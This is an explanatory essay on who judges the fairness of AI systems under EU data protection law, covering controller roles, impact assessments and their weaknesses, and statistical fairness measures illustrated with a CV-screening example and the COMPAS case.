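# Who decides whether an AI system is fair: self-assessment by data controllers and developers, and the case for external review

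## What data protection law means by fairness, and who decides it

European data protection law requires every organisation that handles personal data to do so fairly. The duty covers a dentist's patient files as well as an AI system that ranks job applicants. The organisation that wants to use the data first judges for itself whether the use is fair and records its reasons. In most cases, it then goes ahead without asking anyone. No authority lists fair and unfair uses in advance, and a regulator may or may not examine the result later.

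The main law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and simplify the rules for training AI. Talks with the European Parliament come next, and the existing text applies until those succeed.

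### Controllers, processors, providers and deployers

The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing" (Article 4(7)). A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A supervisory authority, which Article 4 defines as an independent public authority established by a member state, enforces the law. Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission and France's is the CNIL. The national authorities issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

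The Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* define the controller as the party that decides why and how personal data are processed. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool from an AI developer is the controller for the screening, because it decides that software will screen its applicants and which software to use. The employer is still the controller if the data sit on the developer's servers and it never opens them, because a controller need not have access to the data. The developer, which runs the tool on the employer's instructions, is a processor. It can decide practical details, which the Board calls "non-essential means", without becoming a controller.

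The same developer is a controller for a different activity, though, if it gathered thousands of old CVs on its own initiative to train the tool. If developer and employer decide together to reuse the new applicants' files for the next version, they are joint controllers of that reuse. A contract that labels the developer a "processor" is evidence of its role but does not always settle it. Roles are harder to assign in generative AI, since several organisations may help collect one training set. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a consultation version, call for a case-by-case analysis of the roles.

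The EU AI Act, described in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview as the first legal framework on AI anywhere, defines a second set of roles alongside those in the GDPR. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. According to Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, the two laws' roles differ because the AI Act regulates product safety, while the GDPR directly enshrines fundamental rights. A company's AI Act role therefore depends on what it does with the product, and its GDPR role on what it does with the data, and it can hold several roles at once.

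| Activity | GDPR role | AI Act role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer trains the tool on CVs it collected for that purpose | Controller (of the training) | Provider |
| The developer runs the tool on the employer's instructions | Processor | Provider |
| The employer screens its applicants with the tool | Controller (of the screening) | Deployer |
| Both decide together to reuse applicants' files for the next version | Joint controllers | Provider and deployer |

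The division matters because the company responsible for fairness is often not the company that made the decisive choices. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, observed that an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the relevant decisions about the system itself. In hiring, for example, someone has to define a "good employee" before software can look for one, and he gives "rarely late" as a possible definition. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, and so arrive late more often, that definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they do the job. A developer may have chosen it years before the employer bought the tool, but the employer is still the controller of the screening.

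The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) that failing to allocate accountability properly between controllers and processors can itself lead to a breach of the fairness principle. For example, an applicant who wants to contest an automated rejection may find that neither company considers itself the right one to ask. The guidance is now under review because of a change in UK law.

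### An open word and a duty to fill it

Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires controllers to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner in relation to the data subject". Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires fair processing. Neither text defines fairness, and Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, found that the case law had not defined it either.

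Article 5(2) adds the accountability principle, which makes the controller responsible for complying with the principles in Article 5(1), including fairness, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The controller therefore cannot wait for someone else to prove it wrong, but it also writes the first account of why its processing is fair, and usually the only one that exists when a dispute begins.

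Scholars disagree about what fairness means in the GDPR, and therefore about what the controller has to demonstrate. On the narrowest reading, fairness is little more than transparency. Sarah Eskens took this view, as did Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, because the GDPR doesn't define fairness and mentions it only alongside lawfulness or transparency. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) reject this reading in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*. Their best argument is that a controller can be completely open about using a discriminatory system without helping the people the system turns down. They also point out that the legislator chose three distinct words, lawfulness, fairness and transparency, which would be odd if two of them meant the same.

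Damian Clifford and Jef Ausloos, whose work Kasirzadeh and Clifford build on, divide the fairness principle into procedural fairness and fair balancing. Procedural fairness requires the controller to consider data subjects' interests and capacities, especially when giving them information. Fair balancing requires it to weigh their rights and interests and consider how the processing affects them. Both apply before processing starts, when the controller chooses a legal ground or carries out an impact assessment, and afterwards, when people exercise their rights to see, correct or erase their data.

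Gianclaudio Malgieri goes further and judges fairness almost entirely by effects. In a passage that Kasirzadeh and Clifford quote, he argues that fairness depends on "the substantial mitigation of unfair imbalances" that leave people vulnerable, rather than on formal respect for procedures. A controller could therefore follow every procedural rule and still be unfair.

That is a demanding standard, but a controller could read it and not know what to check. Häuselmann and Custers try to make it more concrete by borrowing from related fields of EU law, where judges and regulators have more experience with unfairness. They take good faith, the absence of detrimental effects, and respect for people's autonomy from consumer law. They also take the ban on abusing a dominant position from competition law and extend it to inequalities of power generally. The other three of their seven elements are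 non-discrimination, attention to vulnerability, and accuracy. Each element comes with a question for the controller, such as whether it is abusing a power inequality, or how inaccurate its data and the conclusions drawn from them are.

The paper says that disregarding the listed elements does not currently violate the GDPR, except for non-discrimination, because the focus is on procedure. Yet it also cites binding EDPB decisions on TikTok and Meta as proof that fairness has a meaning of its own, and those decisions already refer to adverse consequences, autonomy and imbalances of power. A controller that ignores these elements therefore probably runs a legal risk today, but it is hard to say how large.

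### The Board's fourteen elements

The nearest thing to an official definition comes from the regulators' board, the EDPB. In its guidelines on data protection by design, finalised in October 2020, it described fairness as a bar on processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the data subject". It then listed fourteen elements of fairness, which include matching people's reasonable expectations, not exploiting their needs or vulnerabilities, and not shifting the risks of the controller's business onto them. Only three deal directly with discrimination or bias: non-discrimination itself, human intervention capable of uncovering machine bias, and regular checks on algorithms.

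The list comes with two worked examples, neither about bias. In one, a search engine earns money from targeted advertising and wants its users to agree to more data collection. The fairness principle stops it from making refusal harder than consent, so it must make the two options equally visible and describe the consequences of each accurately. In the other, a streaming service gives premium subscribers faster customer service. That is allowed, but ordinary subscribers who ask to see or delete their data must still get an answer without undue delay, and within a month at the latest. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB similarly says that online platforms should present the options for their recommender systems equally and not nudge users towards the one that relies on profiling.

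These examples are easy because the controller is plainly steering people or neglecting a right that has a deadline. The list is less helpful in harder cases. For instance, the Board says controllers should avoid imbalances of power or, where they cannot, recognise them and take "suitable countermeasures", but it does not say what makes a countermeasure suitable. It calls the elements "neither exhaustive nor binding" and leaves controllers to assess how to comply in their own circumstances.

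### Equal treatment of groups is not enough

In computer science, "fairness" usually means that a system treats groups such as men and women alike by some statistical measure. In data protection law, fairness includes avoiding discrimination but is much broader.

A ride-hailing app could charge customers more when their phone battery is nearly empty. Häuselmann and Custers mention an allegation that Uber did this. Everyone with a low battery would pay the same surcharge, whatever their sex or ethnic origin. If low batteries were equally common in every group, a comparison between groups would show no disparity, though in practice poorer people may carry older phones. Discrimination law would not help much either, because most such statutes cover only protected characteristics, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, and having a low battery is not one.

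But the customer did not expect the state of a battery to affect the fare, and the app took advantage of a moment of need to charge more. This conflicts with at least two items on the Board's list, expectation and non-exploitation. The ICO's test supports the same conclusion, since it requires organisations to use personal data only in ways that people would reasonably expect and that do not have unjustified adverse effects on them.

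Whether the surcharge is unlawful depends on how fairness is interpreted. If fairness means only transparency, a clear notice about battery-based pricing might be enough to make the surcharge lawful. On Malgieri's reading it would not be, because the imbalance between a stranded customer and the company remains even after the customer reads the notice. Häuselmann and Custers place personalised pricing among the practices that people consider unfair even though the GDPR allows them. Until a regulator or court takes up the case, the company that profits from the surcharge decides which interpretation to apply.

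### Who decides

Kasirzadeh and Clifford have this situation in mind when they say that controllers play a key role in determining what is fair. They argue that the standard is open and depends on context, that the Court of Justice had not ruled on what fairness means in concrete settings, and that the GDPR relies on commercial organisations to take fairness into account in the meantime. Supervisory authorities and courts can still overrule controllers. Kasirzadeh and Clifford add that a company's whole business model may be hard to reconcile with the fairness principle. Following the procedures is then the only part of compliance that the company can fully control, and one would expect it to put its effort there.

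Their argument rests on legal texts and official guidance, with no data on how controllers behave. It establishes that the law gives controllers a great deal of discretion, but not that they misuse it. There is also a reasonable case for letting controllers assess fairness first, because they know what the data are for and how the system works. An outsider would have to learn both before saying anything useful about a standard that depends so much on context.

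The controller knows the most about the processing, but it also has an interest in finding it fair. Häuselmann and Custers point out that the controller decides the purpose and legal basis of the processing, how long to keep the data and with whom to share them, while data subjects can influence hardly any of this. They also complain that the GDPR is full of balancing exercises and draws no red lines, so controllers can weigh interests in their own favour. Their seven questions have the same problem, because the controller would answer them, and a company will rarely conclude that it is abusing its power over its customers. Better definitions would leave less room for self-serving answers, but someone outside the company would still have to check the answers.

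In self-assessment, an organisation judges whether its own system complies with the law. This includes assessments by an internal ethics team or an in-house data protection officer, however conscientious they are. External review is any examination by someone outside the organisation, and it takes very different forms. A supervisory authority has legal powers and can impose fines, and it may also advise companies before anything has gone wrong. Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes its dealings with AI projects from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). A commercial auditor is also external, although the company being audited typically chooses it, pays it and agrees what it will examine. A certifier checks a system against a fixed standard, so its review can be no better than that standard. Journalists and academics who test a system uninvited have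 no obligations to the company, but they usually have to work without the training data or the company's own records.

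## How a controller judges fairness in its own impact assessment

The GDPR requires a controller to write down its judgement before it begins any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. Articles 35 and 36 govern this document, called a data protection impact assessment. Under the previous law, a 1995 directive, regulators checked risky processing in advance, and organisations had to notify them of most other processing. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) dates the change to 25 May 2018, when Article 35 replaced the notification duties.

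Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a year and wants to buy software that scores CVs, so that its recruiters read only the top fifth. The retailer is the controller of the screening. At almost every step of the impact assessment, it makes the decision itself and doesn't have to show that decision to anyone outside.

### Deciding whether the risk is high

The retailer first decides whether it needs an assessment. Article 35(3) always requires one in three situations. The first is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The others are large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

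The retailer would have a weak argument if it objected that its recruiters make the decisions and the software only sorts applicants. Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35(3)(a) does not contain that word. Four in five applicants would also never reach a recruiter.

For cases outside the three situations, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, published nine criteria in 2017. They include scoring people, large-scale processing, using innovative technology and handling data about vulnerable people such as employees. Processing that meets at least two of them, as CV scoring does, will usually need an assessment, and Rijo notes that a single criterion can be enough. Each national authority also publishes its own list of processing that requires an assessment.

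A retailer that reads all this in good faith will conclude that it needs an impact assessment. If it decides it does not, it should record its reasons, but it does not have to send them to anyone. The retailer risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if a regulator later finds that it skipped a compulsory assessment.

### What goes into the document

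Article 35(7) requires the controller, at a minimum, to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out its measures against those risks. The law prescribes no format. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is the clearest guide to what regulators now expect. It comes with instructions, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026).

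The controller decides what to include in the description, and the form has a box for recording what it left out and why. The retailer could easily leave out the software's training, since the developer is the controller for that. But if the developer trained the software to treat punctuality as the mark of a good employee, the choice that matters most for fairness falls outside the retailer's assessment. The developer, as the retailer's processor, must assist it, but the retailer has to know what to ask for.

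The retailer next assesses necessity and proportionality. The EDPB expects evidence that the processing works as intended and is the least intrusive option, including evidence about the alternatives. The retailer might compare the software with a shorter application form or two more recruiters. The retailer itself must then weigh the benefits for applicants, society and its own business, including its savings, against the harm, so that the processing is "proportional and fairly balanced". This is close to what Clifford and Ausloos call fair balancing.

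The Board's treatment of risk is more helpful. It separates accidents and attacks, such as a hacker copying the CVs, from risks that "exist even if everything works exactly as designed". Unfairness in hiring is usually the second kind. If the software marks down career breaks, many mothers will drop in the ranking without any malfunction or data leak. A company whose IT security team does its risk assessments could easily miss such risks, but the form has a separate table for them.

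### Whom the employer has to ask

If the retailer has a data protection officer (DPO), a specialist who advises on the law and monitors compliance, Article 35(2) requires it to seek the officer's advice, but it does not have to follow that advice. In June 2026 CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' organisations, asked the Board to state explicitly in the template that a controller may reject the advice, but should record its reasons if it does. The confederation was partly worried that people would otherwise think the officer makes the decision.

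The GDPR forbids the retailer from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing this job, but the officer still works for the company whose project is under review, as an employee or under contract. The advice may be most useful to an outsider later, when a regulator obtains the file. The EDPB template has a section for the officer's conclusions and how the controller acted on them, so the regulator can see whether the officer warned the company.

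Applicants have a weaker position. Under Article 35(9), the controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate", a judgement left to the controller, and the article allows for the protection of commercial interests. In recruitment, the people affected are also future applicants, who cannot yet be identified, and a works council represents only existing employees. The retailer could consult last year's applicants, a trade union or a disability organisation, but it could also write that consultation was not feasible. The template would then require an explanation, which Article 35 itself does not, but a sentence or two would be enough to complete that field.

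### Scoring what remains

The controller then rates each risk, plans measures to reduce it, and rates it again. The usual formula is likelihood multiplied by severity, with both rated in words rather than numbers. The grid below rearranges one from *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions.

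| Severity of the harm | Likelihood: unlikely | Likelihood: low | Likelihood: high | Likelihood: very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

One risk is that the software marks down applicants over fifty. If the retailer rates the likelihood "high" and the harm "significant", the overall rating is very high. If it then promises a yearly bias check and changes the ratings to "unlikely" and "limited", the overall rating drops to low, although the software is the same and the first check is a year away.

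A controller could sincerely choose either severity rating. Losing one application is a limited harm to someone with three other offers and a significant one to someone who has been out of work for a year. The EDPB treats the involvement of many people, or of people in a dependent position such as workers, as a reason to rate a risk higher, and it warns that a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. But it lets the controller choose the method, define the levels and set the threshold of acceptable risk.

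The threshold matters because it determines whether a regulator hears about the project. In practice, regulators look at the risk that remains after mitigation. Read literally, Article 36(1) might instead require consultation whenever the risk would be high without mitigation, which would cover nearly every assessment. If the retailer finds that the risk is still high after mitigation and wants to go ahead, it must consult the supervisory authority first. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases.

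A retailer that rates the remaining risk as high faces a delay of up to fourteen weeks and scrutiny from a regulator, while one that rates it as medium can start at once. A company that wants the software in place for the Christmas hiring season therefore has a reason to prefer "medium", even if nobody there means to deceive anyone.

On the last page of the EDPB template, the controller ticks one of four boxes to reject the processing, approve it, approve it on conditions, or consult the authority. A responsible official, such as the chief executive, signs off the decision. Justifying the decision in the space below the boxes is optional, which is strange because the template calls for justification almost everywhere else, even for how long the controller will keep each item of data.

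The GDPR does not require the controller to publish the finished assessment, so it can stay inside the company unless the authority asks for it. The template has a yes-or-no box for publication, and the EDPB says only that publishing "may be a good practice", with sensitive details such as security left out. A rejected applicant has no right under Article 35 to see the document in which the controller judged the screening fair. The controller must review its assessment at least when the risk changes, for example because the developer has shipped a new model, but the controller also has to notice the change itself.

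### Fairness in the regulators' guidance

A controller that wanted to take fairness seriously would naturally look at what regulators had written about these assessments. For years it would have found very little. Kasirzadeh and Clifford reviewed the guidance available by early 2021 and found no reference to the fairness principle in any of the following:

- the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on impact assessments
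- the EDPS's report on the assessments that EU institutions had carried out
- the general guidance of the French and Irish authorities
- the French authority's assessment method
- the UK regulator's template

The UK regulator mentioned fairness elsewhere, but only in passing. In its general guidance, it said that an assessment may help demonstrate compliance with fairness and transparency requirements. In its AI guidance, it asked controllers to explain variations or margins of error in a system's performance that might affect fairness.

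The paper offers two tentative explanations. Regulators have traditionally seen the assessment as part of accountability, and so as a matter of following the right procedure. The assessment is also done before processing starts, when there are no outcomes to judge.

Searching for the fairness principle by name can make the gap look bigger than it was. The Working Party's nine criteria include data about vulnerable people and processing that keeps someone from using a service, which are both fairness concerns even though they aren't labelled that way. But the criteria only help a controller decide whether to do an assessment, not how to judge fairness during one.

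Kasirzadeh and Clifford argue that the fairness principle applies anyway, and they find at least three places where it enters Article 35 without being named. The first is the meaning of "high risk" in Article 35(1). The second is Article 35(3)(a), on automated evaluation, because automated decisions can be biased. Here they cite Philipp Hacker's remark that it would be odd to call a racially discriminatory model fair. The third is the required contents of the assessment, above all the test of necessity and proportionality in Article 35(7)(b). The retailer therefore has to consider fairness when it decides whether to do an assessment and again when it writes one. Kasirzadeh and Clifford add that failing to do the assessment properly would itself seem to breach the fairness principle.

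The EDPS guidance of November 2025 fills part of the gap with a full section on fairness. The section begins with the broad legal idea, including the effects on people individually and as a group, and the imbalance of power between controllers and data subjects. It then adopts a narrower meaning for the purposes of the guidance, which is that controllers must "identify, measure and mitigate" bias.

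The EDPS describes five sources of unfairness and lists technical measures for each: poor-quality training data, biased training data, a model that memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns, bias from the design of the algorithm, and people misreading the results. The retailer would recognise much of this, including the examples of a system that learns from past hiring that men suit certain jobs and a postcode that stands in for household income. The EDPS also recommends documenting how accurate a system is for different groups, and it tells institutions that buy AI to evaluate the risks before they commit any money. If the retailer did the same, it could make accuracy figures for each group a condition of purchase.

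But the guidance is for EU institutions, not private employers, and the EDPS states that nobody should rely on it as a set of compliance guidelines. The EDPS also says that deciding how likely and how serious a risk is, and whether to accept it, is "better left to each organisation in line with their own risk criteria". The guidance's five risks all concern bias or error, so the ride-hailing app's battery surcharge could pass all of these checks.

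The EDPB could have used its template to cover the wider principle of fairness. The template gives fairness its own row, the first in a table of the Article 5 principles, where the controller lists its measures, discusses whether they are appropriate and effective, and ticks "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented". The row is otherwise blank. In the explainer, the EDPB names data minimisation, purpose limitation and accuracy as examples of the principles in the table but doesn't discuss fairness. It also doesn't refer the reader there to its fourteen elements of fairness from 2020, which would have been an easy way to fill the row. It cites the guidelines that contain them a few paragraphs later, for a different table.

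Under the explainer, a controller may tick "implemented" only if the measure is operating in practice and there is evidence that it works. A paragraph about the retailer's commitment to equal opportunities should therefore not be enough. The rule does not specify what the evidence should show, or for which groups.

Some local templates go a little further. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that also covers the AI Act's separate fundamental rights impact assessment, has a heading for fairness in processing. That part is less than a page long according to the table of contents, which lists both it and the next part, on data minimisation, as beginning on page 28.

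The Board's template is not final. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the announcement of 14 April, invited comments until 9 June. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* says the Board will review the responses before it adopts a final version. After that, the Board expects every national authority to adopt the template or make its own compatible with it. Controllers will not have to use it, but a form that every authority accepts is likely to become the normal one, so what the Board finally writes about the fairness row could matter a good deal.

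### Evidence on completed assessments

Most assessments never leave the company, so outsiders can't easily find out how well controllers do all this. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), Leonardo Iwaya and colleagues reviewed research on how organisations carry out privacy impact assessments, a category that includes the GDPR's version. They found 45 studies, only four of them quantitative. They reported contradictory results and weaknesses in the methods of the qualitative studies, and concluded that the field needed much more primary research. There are too few studies to show what share of assessments are good, let alone what share judge fairness well.

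Regulators could find out more easily, because they can demand the documents. The EDPS surveyed EU institutions' assessments, but its report is one of those in which Kasirzadeh and Clifford found no mention of the fairness principle.

Individual cases show that controllers can judge themselves leniently. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona, the football club, rated 14 of 17 risks as low in an assessment and was still fined under Article 35. Cases like this become public because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence about the typical assessment. A high share of low ratings does not prove bad faith either, because many risks in an ordinary project are low.

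### The proposal to amend Article 35

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the national lists under Article 35 with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that needs an impact assessment and one of processing that does not. It would also introduce a common template and method for the assessments. The EDPB would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission could revise them before adopting them.

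The lists address inconsistency between countries. Rijo recounts that when national authorities drew up their own lists in 2018, the Board issued 22 opinions on the drafts, asking some authorities to add types of processing and others to remove them. With a single list, a retailer operating in several countries would know sooner whether it needed an assessment.

The common method might matter more for fairness. If it fixed the levels of severity and the threshold of acceptable risk, the retailer could no longer set them to suit itself. Little would change if the method only required controllers to explain their own scales, as the draft template does. Either way, the retailer would still do the rating, and the proposal would not require it to publish the result or have an outsider check it.

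The European Commission argues that simpler rules for low-risk processing would let companies concentrate on high-risk processing. It estimates that the whole package would save at least €5 billion over three years, but gives no separate figure for impact assessments. It did not prepare a full impact assessment of its own proposal, saying that the amendments are "targeted and technical" and offer few real alternatives to compare.

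The governments agreed their position on the data part of the package in October, but it is not yet law. The EU adopted the AI part, by contrast, in July 2026, postponing the AI Act's duties for hiring systems to December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report on the data part in June (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. National leaders had asked for a deal on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to a Council of the EU paper.

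### Supervised self-regulation and its critics

There is a theory behind all this discretion. Reuben Binns, in *Data protection impact assessments: a meta-regulatory approach* (2017), described the assessment as meta-regulation, in which the state supervises how companies regulate themselves instead of giving them detailed rules. No authority has the staff to examine every CV-screening tool in Europe, but one can make each employer examine its own tool and then check whether the employer did so properly.

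The retailer also knows which jobs involve early shifts, and so whether punctuality is fair to score. It can change a specification before signing a contract, which is much cheaper than replacing software that has already rejected thousands of people. Kasirzadeh and Clifford are sceptical about much of the arrangement, but they accept that doing the assessment thoroughly will often be a large part of acting fairly.

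Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri make a related case in *Algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR* (2021). They see the assessment as a link between the GDPR's two ways of governing algorithms, individual rights and the oversight of whole systems. If the retailer has worked out how its software treats different groups, it can give a rejected applicant a much better explanation. But they also criticise the GDPR for not requiring publication and for giving the people affected a weak role, so they are defending what the assessment could become as much as what Article 35 now requires.

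The main objection comes from research on American employers. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a law is vague, companies respond with visible structures such as policies, training and grievance procedures, and courts gradually come to accept those structures as compliance. She, Linda Krieger, Scott Eliason and other colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout and when they had to rule on something in the organisation that was not directly observable.

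Ari Waldman applied the argument to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He found that companies handed the work to compliance staff and software vendors, and that audits, training and paper trails took the place of protection. The same could happen with an impact assessment. The retailer could write "annual bias training for recruiters" in the fairness row and tick "implemented". Years later, the document would still look like evidence that the retailer had dealt with fairness, although the training doesn't change how the software ranks people.

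Both studies are about the United States, which has different laws and regulators, so they don't show that European controllers behave the same way. But the conditions Edelman described are all present. The fairness principle is vague, a rejected applicant has little power, and nobody can see bias in a ranking model from one rejection.

Binns's model depends on a regulator that reads the assessments and can tell a careful one from a careless one. Article 36 is poorly designed for that, because controllers have to send the regulator only the assessments in which they admit that the remaining risk is high. An employer that has underestimated the risk, whether from haste or self-interest, concludes that it doesn't need to consult the regulator.

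## How the choice of fairness measure decides the result

A retailer that wanted to put evidence in the fairness row of its impact assessment would probably start by choosing a fairness measure, a statistic that compares how the CV-screening software treats different groups. Kasirzadeh and Clifford mention more than twenty definitions of fairness in the research literature. The same software can satisfy one definition exactly and fail another badly, so the choice of measure can decide the result before anyone runs a test.

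### Measures that compare groups

The usual measures depend on each applicant's group, whether the software selected them, and whether they were in fact qualified. In the formulas below, S = 1 means the software selected the applicant, Q = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and A and B are the groups. The vertical bar means "given", so P(S = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the software selects.

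- Demographic parity: P(S = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | B). The software selects the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity: P(S = 1 | Q = 1, A) = P(S = 1 | Q = 1, B). It selects the same share of the qualified people in each group. This share is the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(S = 1 | Q = 0, A) = P(S = 1 | Q = 0, B). The software also selects the same share of the unqualified people in each group, the false positive rate.
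- Predictive parity: P(Q = 1 | S = 1, A) = P(Q = 1 | S = 1, B). A selected person is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other, and a perfectly accurate tool would fail it whenever one group had a higher proportion of qualified people. However, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for hiring in equal proportions.

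Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the retailer. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. The software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| All applicants selected | 450 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 |
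| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds hold exactly. Demographic parity fails, because group B's selection rate is 0.53 times group A's. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and New York City's compulsory bias audits report the same kind of ratio. Predictive parity also fails, because a third of the people selected from group B are unqualified, against a ninth in group A. A recruiter who noticed this difference would have a reason to take recommendations of candidates from group B less seriously.

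The developer could advertise the software as equally accurate for both groups, and a trade union could object that the software selects people from group A at almost twice the rate of the other group, and both claims would be true.

### Why no tool can satisfy all the measures

A developer could not fix this with more skill or effort. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of selected people who are qualified.

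The qualified people whom the software selects make up p × TPR of the group, and the unqualified people whom it selects make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among the selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is therefore:

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

Rearranging gives the equation that Chouldechova derived:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, as in the table. If both groups had the same PPV and TPR, only p could differ on the right-hand side, so groups with different base rates would have to have different false positive rates. The exceptions are extreme, such as a tool that never selects an unqualified person.

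The retailer could require an 89% PPV in group B too, while still finding 80% of the qualified people there. By the equation, group B's false positive rate would then have to fall to 2.5%, against 10% in group A, so the software would no longer satisfy equalised odds. The software would also select only 180 people from group B, so the selection-rate ratio would drop from 0.53 to 0.40.

It could aim for the four-fifths ratio instead. If it still selected 450 people from group A, it would need 360 from group B, where only 200 are qualified, so at least 160 of them would be unqualified. If it cut group A's selections to 300, at least 200 of that group's 500 qualified people would be rejected.

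Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova confirmed both findings. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white ones, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's measure could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

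The error rates were still clearly unequal when the cut-off for "high risk" was raised from ProPublica's score of 4 to 7, as some critics said it should have been. Criminal history did not fully account for the gap either. Even after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend.

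In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being qualified are in fact qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of qualified people, or if it predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting them only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

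The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the retailer would face the same conflict if it went back to human recruiters. But how much the conflict matters in practice depends on the numbers. Chouldechova showed that for COMPAS, where the base rates were 12 points apart, a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. The retailer's base rates are 30 points apart, so it has much less room for compromise.

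### Measures that compare individuals

Other researchers have tried to define fairness for one person at a time. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the idea that similar people should get similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is how much they differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the purposes of the job. M(x) is the set of chances the software gives applicant x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points.

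The result depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are. If the retailer treats punctuality as a relevant difference between people, a ranking by punctuality will satisfy the formula. Dwork and colleagues saw this problem and imagined that a regulator would typically impose the definition of similarity, or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. An impact assessment works in nearly the opposite way, because the company sets the definition itself.

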